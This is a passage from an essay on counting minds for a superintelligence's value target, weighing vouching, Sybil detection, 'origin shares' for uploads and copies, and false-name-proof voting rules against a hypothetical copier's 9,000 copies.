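In vouching schemes, existing members confirm that a newcomer is real and unique. Duniter, a community currency, requires a minimum number of certificates from members. Proof of Humanity requires a video and a deposit as well as a member's endorsement. BrightID has people connect with one another at regular online parties and verifies those whose connections score highly enough.

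Adler and colleagues warned that vouching can't rule out a second account, and Ford explains why. Friends can confirm that somebody plays the piano because they have heard it, but a second account is easy to hide from them. A person could attend two BrightID parties with different guests and use a different name at each. Ford also objects to asking friends about second accounts, because people have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate.

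Computer scientists have tried to detect fake accounts from the pattern of links in a social network. SybilGuard (2006) and its successors, including SybilLimit and SybilRank, assume that an attacker can easily link thousands of fake accounts to one another but must work to befriend each real person. The fake accounts should therefore form a dense cluster with few links to everyone else, and the algorithms look for that bottleneck.

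This works only against an attacker who builds such a cluster. Ford observes that many people on social networks accept requests from strangers, so links to real people may be cheap, and a rich attacker could afford them even if they were expensive. Many users might also cheat on a small scale, each running two or three false accounts attached to separate groups of real friends, which would leave no cluster for an algorithm to find. The algorithms might also reject an honest but isolated community because it looks like an attack.

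The copies would make both kinds of error worse. If all 9,000 lived and worked mainly with one another, they could form about 40 million links, and an algorithm might reject the whole group even though they are real. If they moved to different cities and made separate friends, they would look like any other newcomers. The algorithm would measure how well each copy had settled in, which has little to do with whether it is a person or how much weight it should have.

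The copies could pass a vouching scheme without lying. They could vouch for one another, and new friends and colleagues would vouch for them sincerely. The copier's old friends might too, since a schoolfriend who was asked whether she knew each mind could truthfully say yes all 9,001 times. Vouching would also admit many of the 100 single uploads, whose families would recognise them, but it might exclude those who had outlived everyone they knew.

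### What each method does to the test case

| Method | What it really counts | Share of the copier's line |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering in person | Human bodies in a room | 0.1% |
| Scanning living eyes | Distinct irises | 0.1% |
| Tests for humans | Minds that reason as humans do | 89.1% |
| Vouching | Minds that members will vouch for | Up to 90.0% |

The first two rows assume that everyone attends or enrols and that the scanner makes no mistakes. The last figure assumes that the copier controls the forged records and that the copies vouch for them.

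Only the two methods tied to the body stop the copier. Either one leaves 1,000 members and excludes the 9,000 copies and the 100 single uploads, even though these make up 90% of the minds on the register.

Better cryptography wouldn't change this result. Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) aim to give proofs of personhood a rigorous foundation in *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, but their framework still relies partly on trusted authorities to attest that each person is unique. It would therefore depend on those authorities' definition of a person.

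### The case for counting only humans

The best argument for a humans-only base is that it completely stops copying from adding members, without requiring anyone to understand digital minds. A drafter wouldn't have to decide whether an upload is conscious, how long two copies must live apart before they become different people, or how to count a system that can split and merge. If uploads turned out to have no inner life and no other claim to be persons, the rule would have wrongly excluded no one. Human bodies are also hard to multiply, since nobody can produce 9,000 like-minded adults in a year.

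Ordinary people could also check the count by tallying the people in a filmed hall and comparing the total with a published list. This is a considerable advantage for a project that needs the trust of people who can't audit its software, because few of us could verify an AI's claim to have inspected every mind on a register.

Excluding digital minds need not be permanent, since the extrapolated humans could choose to admit them later. Defenders of the exclusion can add that humans who care about digital minds would want them treated well, and so would represent their interests from the start.

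### The case against

The uploads' treatment would depend on how many humans cared about them and how strongly. Some humans would own the machines that uploads run on and benefit from the uploads' work. The copier knows the copies better than any other human does, but has only 0.1% of the weight and may see them mainly as a way to gain influence. The single uploads might have living relatives to defend them, but their right to be counted shouldn't depend on whether those relatives are sympathetic.

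The rule also draws an odd line between ways of escaping death. Suppose two sisters are dying. One has her brain frozen, and the other has hers scanned and goes on living as an upload, talking to her children every day. A rule that follows Yudkowsky in counting people frozen at death, but excludes uploads, would count only the first sister. Anyone who accepts substrate non-discrimination must reject that result if the upload has the same kind of inner life as the woman who was scanned.

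The argument from peace also weakens. In the test case, 9,100 uploads would have been told that their wishes don't count, and some of them might control computers or money that the project needed.

The rule could even let a few people capture the result. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 living humans became uploads before the AI made its count, perhaps to avoid dying of old age. The ten who kept their bodies would then each have 10% of the weight. Anyone who wanted more influence could stay in a body and encourage others to upload.

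A humans-only base is reasonable while uploads remain hypothetical, because it can't yet wrong anyone in this way. Once people like the 100 single uploads exist, excluding them is much harder to justify, because it isn't needed to stop the copier. If all 100 joined the 1,000 living humans, they would together hold 9.1% of the weight, and the copier's share would fall from 0.1% to 0.09%.

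## Giving each original person one share to divide among copies

A rule that counts births instead of living bodies can admit the 100 single uploads without letting anyone gain from copying. Every original person, meaning someone who began life as a human and still exists in some form, brings one unit of influence to the count. This unit is an origin share, and four provisions settle what happens to it:

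- If the person's body dies and an upload carries on, the upload inherits the whole share.
- If the body is still alive, the person and the upload divide the share between them.
- Anyone who makes further copies divides their own holding with those copies, and the parts must add up to what they held before.
- Nobody can sell a share or give it to someone outside the line.

Each line of copies divides one share, so its total weight stays the same however many members it has. The rule is therefore split-neutral, like a currency that weights users by their coins. But the rule assigns shares by birth, and a person can't buy a second birth as they could buy more coins.

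Under origin shares, running on faster hardware doesn't give an emulation more voting power either. A contributor to *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy in a world of emulated people, asked whether an emulation running at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, since it would experience 40 years during a government's four-year term. A backup file of someone who is already running adds no share, but a file that is the only remaining version of someone keeps that person's share.

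### Who proposed it

Shulman and Bostrom suggested in half a sentence that a duplicator share one vote with the duplicates, but they didn't explain how to divide it. In a slightly fuller version from a contributor to *Ideas wanted*, everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and whoever makes a copy divides that vote with the copy. If copies start out with the opinions of the person they came from, the political balance changes only when somebody changes their mind.

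The fullest statement comes from Roger Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, a post in his series on ethics and AI. Dearnaley argues that uploads would have human desires and would resent being second-class citizens, and that people who expected to upload would campaign for upload rights while still alive. A society therefore has to either prevent uploading or give uploads rights, which requires a way to count them. Dearnaley would count the original biological individuals, so an upload inherits the vote of the person it once was, and any copies "split or assign" that vote among themselves. In December 2025 he restated the rule and called it the only solution he had found to vote-packing, though he allowed that there might be others.

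One reader objected that Dearnaley relies too much on a human instinct for fairness, since for long periods most people were slaves or had almost no power, and even today no country lets everyone vote. Dearnaley replied that complex societies can't safely keep a large oppressed class because a few angry people with technical skills can do enormous damage. The reader liked this argument but wondered if it applied to uploads, because someone could simply power down the troublemakers or copy them less often. This is a good reason not to base the rule on fear of sabotage, because if uploads have a claim to be counted, they have it whether or not anyone can switch them off.

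Dearnaley also goes too far by proposing to divide a person's human rights and moral worth among the copies along with the vote. On that view, torturing one of the copier's 9,000 copies would be about a nine-thousandth as bad as torturing anyone else. A drafter should divide only influence over the value target.

### Dividing a share within a line

A person and their copies could split their one share equally, give all of it to one of them, or vote on how to use it.

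A single holder is easiest for the AI, which would have only one mind to extrapolate. But it would leave 9,000 people with no weight, and the copier would probably choose itself. A reader of Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested that people should decide how their copies will treat one another before making any, while they don't yet know which copy they will be. Someone in that position would be unlikely to accept a one in 9,001 chance of being the holder. Another reader asked what would happen if a copy later changed its goals and couldn't persuade the others to release it from the agreement.

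A vote within the line gives every member a say, but 4,501 members could direct the whole share against the wishes of the other 4,500. Equal fractions are better because the AI can weigh each member's wishes separately, so the result reflects disagreements within the line.

Dividing a line's share equally among everyone in it at the time of the count can still reward copying within the line. Suppose a line has 9,001 members and one of them, herself a copy, makes 9,001 copies of herself. The line now has 18,002 members, and she and her copies hold just over half of its share. To prevent this, the rule has to let her divide only her own fraction, so that she and her copies together still hold 1/9,001 of the share.

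One reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* compared the value target to a rich ancestor's estate. Under a simple bequest, children born to an heir after the ancestor's death draw on that heir's portion. Under a family trust, all the descendants might benefit equally, which favours whoever has the most children. Origin shares should work like the bequest, with each person's copies dividing that person's one share.

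The order of copying could also distort the fractions. If the original gave each new copy half of its remaining share, the first copy would get half of the full share and the tenth would get less than a thousandth, leaving the original with the same amount as the tenth. A drafter can avoid this by treating all copies made from one scan as a single batch, regardless of when each copy first runs.

Deletion creates a much worse problem. By making 9,000 copies, the copier has cut its own weight to a tiny fraction of a share. If a deleted copy's fraction returns to the rest of the line, the copier can recover a full share by deleting all 9,000 the night before the count. The reader who drew the comparison with an estate noted that an heir who kills another heir after the ancestor dies usually loses their inheritance, but one who kills beforehand may still collect if the will makes no exception.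 The membership rule should explicitly make that exception, so that a fraction can pass to the surviving members after an accident but never to anyone who caused the loss.

### The register under origin shares

Each of the register's 1,100 original persons has one share, or 0.09% of the total. The other 999 living humans together hold 90.8%, and each single upload has the same weight as a living human.

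The copier's line also has one share. Its 9,001 members divide that share equally, so each has 1/(1,100 × 9,001) of the total, or about one part in 9.9 million. In a headcount of running minds, each copy would have one part in 10,100, so the rule reduces a copy's weight by a factor of about 980. The rule also removes an oddity of the humans-only rule. If 990 of the 1,000 living humans uploaded themselves, the ten who kept their bodies would gain nothing, because all 1,000 would still have one share each.

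The rule doesn't catch forgeries. If the 900 forged records each claimed a separate birth and the certifier believed them, they would hold 900 of 2,000 shares, or 45%. The copier could also pass off its copies as single uploads of 9,000 different people who had died, which would return the line to 89.1% if the deception worked. One false birth would gain a full share, as much as the copier's whole line would get if they were recognized as copies, so attackers would stop making copies and start inventing original people. The certifier therefore has to trace where each mind came from. An AI able to model minds could do this fairly well, because 9,000 minds that remember the same childhood probably came from one person, but an attacker might try to edit those memories first.

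### Copies made without consent

In its simplest form, the rule lets an attacker take away someone's influence by copying them. Suppose a thief steals an upload's file and runs 999 copies. The victim is left with a thousandth of their original share. If the copies still want what the victim wants, this hardly affects the result. But if the thief edits the copies to pursue the thief's aims, 99.9% of the victim's share goes toward those aims.

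Doing this to all 100 single uploads would give the thief's aims about 9% of the total. A thief who could also secretly scan the other 999 living humans would end up with 99.9% of the total after making about 1.1 million edited copies. So under a rule meant to protect people from a copier, a kidnapper could take almost all of their shares. Bostrom and Shulman similarly think that pirating digital minds can amount to "kidnapping and human trafficking".

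The drafter can close this gap by taking each copy's weight from the share of whoever decided to make it. The victim keeps a full share, and the 999 copies draw their weight from the thief's share. If the thief has edited the copies to agree with the thief, they add nothing to the weight the thief already had. If a company made the copies, their weight would have to come from the shares of the people in the company who decided to make them.

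A contributor to *Ideas wanted* proposed a harsher version, in which an illegal clone takes over all its maker's legal rights, including property. Another asked what would happen if someone made 100 clones before being stopped, since a hundredth of one person's property, vote and welfare entitlement might be too little to live on. This is a serious objection to dividing everything a person has, but it is less serious if only influence is divided and the copies have their full rights in other respects.

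It may be impossible to tell the victim from the stolen copies, because emulations have no obvious original. But instances that the thief hasn't edited will want much the same things as the victim, so the AI can divide the victim's share among them without changing the result much. The danger comes from the edited instances, which the AI can recognise by their edits.

### Twins, mergers and a century apart

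Identical twins come from a single fertilised egg, so a careless definition of "original person" would give them one share between them. Dearnaley observes in his restatement that nobody has ever suggested counting twins as half a person each. His answer is that weight comes with birth, so twins get one share each because they are born separately. Twins also separate before either has any wishes that could be duplicated, whereas the copier was an adult with firm opinions when it made its copies.

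But birth is a useful unit mainly because it is slow. Dearnaley accepts that human cloning would become a problem if someone also found a way to produce adults in much less than 18 years. His general test is that vote-packing returns if any way of making a new voter is significantly faster or cheaper than raising a child, or gives the maker more control over how the voter will vote. This is a better test than whether technology was involved. To be safe, one reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* would have excluded people conceived through IVF from the first round of extrapolation, although they take as long to grow up as anyone else and are no easier to indoctrinate.

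Origin shares also make it easier to handle minds that merge. In an example Wei Dai devised two years before the story, Zaire is one of three people dividing a pie. Zaire splits in two, each copy claims a quarter of the pie, and the copies then merge and own half of it. Under origin shares, each copy would get a sixth, and merging would restore Zaire's original third. Two people with different origins who freely merged would keep both their shares, so they would neither gain nor lose by merging. The drafter would have to treat a forced merger as theft, because otherwise a powerful mind could collect shares by absorbing other people.

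One reader of the story thought that constant splitting and merging would defeat any ethical theory that depends on counting people. Origin shares partly avoid this objection, because the number of births stays the same however often the resulting minds divide and recombine. The AI still has to work out where the minds came from, but it never has to count the individuals that exist at a given moment.

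The rule looks worst when the copies have lived apart for a long time. If the count took place a century after the copying, each of the 9,000 copies would have 40 years of shared memories and 100 years of her own. She might have nothing in common with the others beyond those first 40 years, yet she would count for less than a nine-thousandth as much as a newborn.

One alternative is to let copies earn weight as they diverge. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* suggested giving new copies a vote after a moderate period, and another compared this with making children wait 18 years. Others replied that people could design emulations not to diverge, and that competition would favour people who did so. Even if each copy earned only a hundredth of a full share every year, the copier's line would have 7.6% of the total after one year and a majority after a little over 12 years, which a patient zealot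 could wait for. Keeping one share per original person is unjust to copies who have become different people, but any correction based on time alone would let the next copier plan around it.

### Minds that were never human

A mind built from scratch has no original person whose share it could inherit. Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) avoids this problem by excluding such minds. He argues that moral weight makes sense between evolved beings, which look after their own interests, and that treating a constructed AI the same way is a category error. In his view, a properly aligned AI would care only about human well-being and would refuse moral weight if offered it. This would justify excluding an AI that wanted nothing for itself, but it is a poor reason to exclude one that wanted a say and had whatever capacities make humans persons.

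A drafter who wants to include built minds has to choose what counts as the equivalent of a birth. Suppose a register lists 1,100 original persons, and a developer with 50 models, each running as 1,000 instances, joins it.

| One share for each | Share of the developer's AIs | How to get more |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.09% | Set up more companies |
| Model | 4.3% | Release more variants |
| Instance | 97.8% | Start more instances |

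The first two limits hold only until somebody learns how to get around them, which might take only a few hours. The units are also vague. Dearnaley doubts that anyone can say whether an AI "dies" when it changes persona, when a conversation ends or when its developer retires the model, and he asks whether Claude 3 might live on in Claude 4.5. A reader who debated the rule with him suggested one share for each distinct model, divided among all its instances and successors, but thought even this might be much too generous. Including successors would stop a developer from collecting a share for every update, but the developer could still collect more shares by training unrelated models.

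Invented humans raise the same difficulty. Dearnaley imagines a program that generates complete emulations of people who never existed, as image generators already do with faces. Such an emulation might differ from a single upload only in never having had a body. If each one received a full share, anyone with the program could quickly fill the register with invented people.

Another option is to reserve a fixed portion of the total, perhaps 5%, for all minds with no human original. The original persons would keep the other 95% however many of these minds people built. Shulman and Bostrom make a related point about resources, suggesting that humans with 0.01% of a future made rich by digital minds might be at least 90% as well off, by ordinary human standards, as if they had all of it. A small portion of influence is less reassuring than a small portion of wealth, since those with the rest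 of the influence could outvote its holders on everything. Within the 5%, whoever built the most minds would still have the most weight.

The most consistent way to extend origin shares to built minds is to take their weight from their makers' shares, as with stolen copies. Only births would then add weight to the count. This rule is secure, but it could wrong a million persons if one small company built them. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises Bostrom and Shulman for adapting the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to minds that its basic concepts may not fit. "One birth, one share" is open to the same criticism. It works for uploads because they used to be human, but it gives no guidance about what a being that was never human deserves.

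### Whether a copy could accept the rule

A copy could still complain that she has almost no say because so many others share her origin. How much weight this complaint deserves depends partly on the purpose of voting, and *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, an interview with the New York University philosopher, discusses two possibilities. If voting is meant to gather different perspectives to find the truth, many minds that reason in exactly the same way add little. If it is meant to add up preferences, their number should decide the outcome even though they reason alike, and even if this looks like a tyranny of the majority. CEV does some of both, because it corrects people's mistakes and also gives more weight to what more of them want. A drafter therefore can't dismiss the copies' complaint by pointing out how similar they are.

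The reply is that humans who could clone themselves would accept the same limit. If copying increased a person's weight, the other 1,099 original persons on the register would have a strong reason to copy themselves too. If each of them also made 9,000 copies, every line would again have 0.09% of the weight, but there would be 9.9 million minds to support, each with one part in 9.9 million of the total. Origin shares give a copy that same weight without everyone else having to copy themselves.

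People choosing a rule without knowing who they will be might disagree about it depending on when they choose. Someone who might turn out to be any of the 10,100 running minds has an 89.1% chance of belonging to the copier's line, and so has a selfish reason to prefer a headcount, but the copier created those odds by copying. Someone who chooses before the copying, and might be any of the 1,100 original persons, has no such reason. The earlier position is the right one for judging a rule against copying, because an attacker can't change its odds by making copies.

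The copies on the register may not remember agreeing to this rule, because the copier may not have known of one. A drafter can tell them only that a reasonable person in the copier's place would have agreed, which is a weaker justification than real consent. It is weaker still for a copy whose original never agreed to be copied. Taking her share out of the share of whoever copied her without consent protects everyone else's, but it leaves her with only a fraction of what the person who wronged her was given.

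## Choosing voting rules that extra voters cannot sway

Origin shares only work if someone can trace where every mind came from. A drafter who doubts that anyone can might instead admit every mind and change how the AI combines their wishes, so that extra voters make little or no difference. Economists and computer scientists have studied such voting rules for about two decades and have proved much about their limits. Except where the forged records matter to the point, the examples below assume that a certifier has removed them, leaving the copier's line of 9,001 minds and 1,099 others.

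### Discounting voters who resemble one another

If 9,001 voters are nearly the same, it seems natural to count them as little more than one. In an online discussion of mind copying and democracy, one participant suggested weighting voters by how hard they are to compress, so that a voter who closely resembles many others counts for little. A reader of Wei Dai's story about Dr. Evil similarly proposed giving minds more influence the more they differ from those the AI has already scanned. Both proposals compare the minds themselves, unlike the algorithms that look for clusters of fake accounts in a social network.

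In a simple version, the AI gives each pair of voters a similarity between 0 and 1. Everyone has a similarity of 1 to themselves. A voter's weight is 1 divided by the sum of their similarities to all voters, including themselves. Someone who resembles nobody else has a weight of 1, and two exact duplicates have half each. If *n* voters have similarity *s* to one another and none to outsiders, their combined weight is

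*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*s*).

As the group grows, its weight approaches 1/*s*. If *s* is 0.9, the copier's line weighs 9,001 ÷ 8,101, or about 1.11, and another million copies would add almost nothing.

The copier's best response is to make the copies less alike. The participant who suggested the compression rule noted that a copier could keep the traits that matter and randomly change the rest, such as each copy's favourite colour. If harmless differences cut the similarity to 0.05, the line's weight is 9,001 ÷ 451 = 19.96.

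That is still less than 2% of the total, but only if the copies have nothing in common with anybody else. All human minds resemble one another to some extent. Suppose that any two minds from different lines have a similarity of just 0.01. Each of the other 1,099 members then loses weight for slightly resembling 9,001 copies, and the copier does far better:

| Similarity within the line | Line's share if strangers have nothing in common | Line's share if strangers have a similarity of 0.01 |
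|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 9.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.8% | 64.4% |
| 0.01 | 8.3% | 89.1% |

A drafter could avoid the results in the right-hand column by treating the ordinary resemblance between strangers as zero. This would help against the copier but not help honest people who happen to be alike. Nine like-minded citizens with a similarity of 0.9 have a combined weight of 9 ÷ 8.2 = 1.10, almost the same as the copier and 9,000 copies. Another reader of the Dr. Evil story observed that elections run this way would come close to "one party, one vote", with a fringe group getting only slightly less influence than a major party.

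A new supporter can even weaken a cause. Suppose two people who have nothing in common both want the same law, so their side weighs 2. A third supporter joins, with a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. The first two now weigh two-thirds each and the newcomer weighs a half, so their side's weight falls to 1.83. An enemy could deliberately reduce a dissident's weight to about 0.01 by making 99 minds that resemble the dissident in nearly everything except the one opinion that matters.

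The discount's effect depends on what the AI compares. If it compares only people's aims, the copier can't evade the discount by changing a copy's favourite colour, but the nine citizens lose most of their influence. If it compares everything about people, the citizens keep more of their influence, but the copier can evade the discount through such changes.

A better measure is the fraction of their lives that two minds lived as one person. The nine citizens never lived as one person, so each would count fully. The copies have 40 of their 41 years in common, so their line would weigh about 1.02. After a century apart, they would have 40 of 140 years in common, and the line would weigh 3.5. At human speed, the line would need about 50,000 years to outweigh the other 1,099 members. Copies would therefore earn some weight as they became different people, but a zealot would gain little by making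 copies and waiting. The AI would have to trace the copies to a common past, so this measure is better seen as an amendment to origin shares than as an alternative. It would also need the same protection against thieves who copy their victims.

### Discounts in quadratic funding

Some crowdfunding schemes already discount people who act alike. These schemes use quadratic funding, which divides a pot of subsidies among projects in a way that favours broad support. For each project, the scheme adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. The subsidy is proportional to the difference between this figure and what people gave. If 100 people give $1 each, the figure is 100² = $10,000, or $9,900 more than they gave. If one person gives $100, the figure is 10² = $100, so there is no subsidy. Anyone who can pose as 100 people therefore has a strong reason to do so.

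Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explains in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* how two real people can also cheat. They can each pay a large sum into a fake project that returns the money to them, and keep the subsidy, which grows with the amount they put in. The subsidy is a sum over pairs of contributors, so Buterin proposes multiplying each pair's part by *M*/(*M* + *T*), where *T* measures how much the two people fund the same projects and *M* is a number that the organisers choose. No pair can then extract more than 2*M*, however much they contribute.

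The discount limits what each pair of accounts can take, but a group of *k* accounts contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs and can take up to *k*(*k* − 1)*M*. If *M* is $1, two colluding accounts can get at most $2, while 9,001 can get up to about $81 million. The discount therefore works only alongside another check on how many accounts a person has.

In the discussion of Buterin's proposal, one reader suggested applying the discount to votes, so that two people whose votes had often matched in the past would have less influence on the next poll. Another objected that people who always voted for climate projects because they cared about climate change would end up with meaningless votes, even if they had never coordinated. A defender of the scheme conceded that it penalises people with strong preferences, but argued that this can be good because close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate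 and so need the subsidy less than people who seldom agree.

This is a reasonable defence of a subsidy, because climate campaigners who lose part of it can still spend their own money on the climate. The defence works less well for a value target, because members who lose their weight there may have no other way to affect what the AI does.

The case most like the copier's comes from Gitcoin, which runs quadratic funding rounds. In its example, a company tells its employees to contribute to a project that benefits the company. Checks against Sybil attacks can't stop this, because the employees are all different people. Ohlhaver and colleagues likewise concluded from Idena's failure that nobody could separate the problem of one person controlling many accounts from collusion among real people.

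Later designs account for relationships between contributors. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, propose several that resist collusion. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, trace the problems of one platform's earlier algorithm to its model of people as isolated and selfish, and offer a "connection-oriented" replacement. These designs improve on treating contributors as strangers to one another. But an employee acting on orders makes the same contribution as one who sincerely likes the project, and the copies are more like the sincere employee.

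### Rules under which an extra vote gains nothing

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting under additional identities. Majority rule fails this test. If one person prefers A and two prefer B, the first person can win by casting two extra votes for A.

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out every rule that passes the test and meets two other conditions. One is participation, which means that nobody ever does better by staying at home. The other is neutrality, which means that the rule treats all the options alike. The rules may use chance, and they don't look at who cast which vote. Conitzer proved that they all take the following form:

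- With some fixed probability, which may be zero, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random.
- Otherwise, it draws two of the options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If anyone disagrees, a fair coin decides.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, prove a lemma that explains why the number of voters with the same preferences doesn't affect the result under these rules. Take a rule that doesn't use chance and under which nobody can gain by voting again under a false name or by staying home. Suppose Ann has voted and a second voter with exactly her preferences arrives. If the new vote led to a result Ann liked better, she could have gained by casting it herself under a false name. If it led to a result she liked less, the newcomer would have done better to stay home.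 The new vote therefore can't change the result.

The same reasoning reduces a vote of 100 to 1 to a vote of 1 to 1. A neutral rule cannot favour either side in a tie, so it must decide by a coin flip. Bonifacio and Fioravanti conclude that no neutral rule can satisfy both conditions without using chance, even if it only has to stop people from repeating the same vote.

Suppose the AI must choose between the copier's creed and a future that the other 1,099 members prefer. Under majority rule, the creed wins 9,001 votes to 1,099. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) calls the best false-name-proof rule for two options the unanimity rule. Under that rule, a coin flip decides between the creed and the other future.

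If the copier had made no copies, the vote would have been 1 to 1,099, and a coin would still have decided. The 9,000 copies gain nothing because the copier already had a 50% chance alone. The unanimity rule removes the motive for copying by giving a single dissenter as much power as any number of dissenters. Under origin shares, the copier's line would have 0.09% of the weight.

More options make this worse, and nobody should use such a rule to choose the future. If there are ten possible futures and everyone agrees on which is best, the rule includes that future in its random pair only 20% of the time, so the unanimous favourite loses four times out of five. If one of the ten is a catastrophe that everyone ranks last, it can never win unless the rule sometimes picks at random without looking at the votes. But if a single person ranks it first, it has a 20% chance of being in the pair and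 then a 50% chance of winning the coin toss, or 10% overall.

Dropping neutrality allows some better rules. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe an earlier result about voting on lists of yes-or-no items, where voters' views on one item don't depend on what happens to the others. The rules that work there adopt an item either as soon as one person votes for it or only if everyone does. A drafter could require unanimity, which would give each member a veto over every change the AI proposed. Extra copies would then be useless, because one veto blocks a change just as 9,001 would.

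But the rule would also let one sadist veto a ban on torture. If the drafter instead let any member forbid things, one person could forbid medicine. The result also no longer holds when items affect one another. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee member who would welcome either of two professors but expects chaos if the department hires both. Choices about the future will probably involve many such connections. Someone might welcome billions of new digital minds, for example, but only if the law stopped anyone from owning them.

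### Charging for the extra vote

Conitzer's theorem assumes that extra votes are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) considers a vote between two options in which each extra vote costs the cheat *c*, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth. Under the best rule, a unanimous choice still wins. Otherwise, the leading option wins with probability ½ + *c* × (its lead in votes), up to a maximum of 1. Each extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most *c*, so a cheat never gains by buying one.

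With *c* at 0.15, a lead of 3 to 2 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 5 to 2 wins 95% of the time. Wagman and Conitzer prove that as the number of voters grows, the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1, because close results become rare. The free-vote rule does much worse, becoming a coin toss in any large population that doesn't agree completely.

This is less reassuring when the prize is control of a superintelligence, because the cost of a copy might be tiny compared with what the future is worth to a zealot. If each copy cost a billionth of that value, an option would need a lead of 500 million votes to be certain of winning. That is only about 6% of the world's population, so humanity might manage it on some questions. But if each of Dr. Evil's compressed copies cost him only a trillionth of the prize, even 8.2 billion people voting against him alone would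 win only 50.8% of the time. The drafter has to set *c* for the most determined attacker with the cheapest copies, which leaves almost everyone's vote with very little effect on the outcome.

People who want the same result can also share the cost. Wagman and Conitzer find the best rule that resists such coalitions, and it is much less responsive. With *c* at 0.15, an option leading 5 to 2 wins 66% of the time instead of 95%. If *c* is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring a given option, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time as the population grows. Copying produces such a coalition, because a copier and 9,000 copies that share its aims can split the cost of the next copy 9,001 ways.

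### Protecting the status quo

Another approach accepts that some voters are fake and makes change harder to approve. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) assume that a known fraction σ of the voters are fake, although nobody knows which ones. They want a rule that is safe, meaning that fakes can't change the status quo against the will of the genuine voters, and live, meaning that the genuine voters can still change the status quo if the fakes object. Conitzer's theorem doesn't apply because the rule treats the status quo differently from the other options.

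For a single proposal, their theorem says that the rule is safe if the proposal needs more than ½ + σ/2 of all votes. To see why, suppose that every fake votes for it. The fakes supply σ, and a majority of the genuine voters has to supply more than half of the remaining 1 − σ:

σ + ½(1 − σ) = ½ + σ/2.

If 10% of voters are fake, a proposal needs more than 55% of all votes to pass. Any lower threshold would let the fakes pass a proposal that only a minority of genuine voters support. When all the fakes oppose a proposal, passing it takes about 61% of the genuine voters, which Shahaf and colleagues consider quite reasonable.

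The rule stops being live when σ reaches one-third. The genuine voters then make up two-thirds of the total and the threshold is also two-thirds, so they can't exceed it even if they all agree. Above that point the fake voters can block everything, though the rule still keeps them from imposing anything.

The result in the test case depends on whom the drafter calls fake. If the drafter counts only the 900 forged records as fake, σ is 8.2% and a proposal needs more than 5,950 of the 11,000 votes. The copier's line has 9,001 votes, so it can pass any proposal. The theorem still holds, because it protects the majority of genuine voters, and under this definition the copier's line is that majority.

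If the drafter calls the copies fake as well, σ is 90% and a proposal needs more than 10,450 votes. All 9,900 copies and forgeries together can't reach this without the votes of more than 550 of the 1,100 original people, so they can't force a change that most original people oppose. But the original people can't change anything either unless more than 9,350 of the copies and forgeries join them. The copier no longer controls the future, but it can veto changes. With no forgeries on the register, it would need only 550 copies for a veto, because they would bring σ to one-third.

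The harm a veto does depends on the status quo. If the AI does nothing, people go on dying of diseases it could have cured, and some other project may build a less careful superintelligence. The copier could exploit this by demanding a large share of the future in return for its votes. Delay alone would also help Dr. Evil, since he was losing a race.

Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, extend the method to elections in which some genuine voters don't vote. They add imaginary votes for the status quo and then take an ordinary majority. In their example, three honest voters prefer the status quo, but two of them don't vote, so two fakes outvote the third. Adding two imaginary votes turns the status quo's 2–1 defeat into a 3–2 win. Meir and colleagues prove that no other method balances safety and liveness better when any genuine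 voter might be missing. In CEV, the AI extrapolates people whether or not they vote, so nobody could abstain in the usual sense. But a certifier might overlook an uncontacted tribe or an upload on a private server, and imaginary votes would guard against decisions made without them.

Shahaf and colleagues also cover votes on a number. Suppose people vote on what share of the world's computing power to set aside for new minds, and the median vote is higher than the present share. The rule discards the highest votes, up to the fraction σ, and takes the median of the rest. If that median is still higher than the present share, it becomes the new share. Fake voters can't push the share past the genuine voters' median, but again, genuine voters are guaranteed to be able to move it only if fewer than a third of all voters are fake.

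All of this requires an estimate of σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking whether randomly chosen voters are genuine, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles. An AI could check a sample of minds far more thoroughly. But if it could recognise each copy, the drafter would not need a rule designed for unidentifiable fakes, because the AI could divide one origin share among the copies.

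### Whether coherence already blunts copying

A defender might say that CEV needs no special voting rule, because the AI should act only where most people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group of animal-rights activists who strongly objected should be able to prevent it. On this view, the 1,099 other members could block the copier's creed in the same way.

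A high approval threshold could hold off a copier for a while, but a copier who can keep making copies will eventually meet any threshold short of unanimity. Suppose the AI acts only if 90% of the minds on the register agree. The copier's line has 89.1%, so it needs only 890 more copies. With a 99% threshold, it would need about 100,000 more.

A high threshold also makes it easier to block what others want. Under the 90% requirement, the copier needs 122 copies to hold more than a tenth of the votes and stop the other 1,099 members from agreeing on anything. Under the 99% requirement, it needs 11. Feeling strongly might not protect the other members, since Arbital acknowledges that a large enough group with enough to gain could override even a minority's strong objection.

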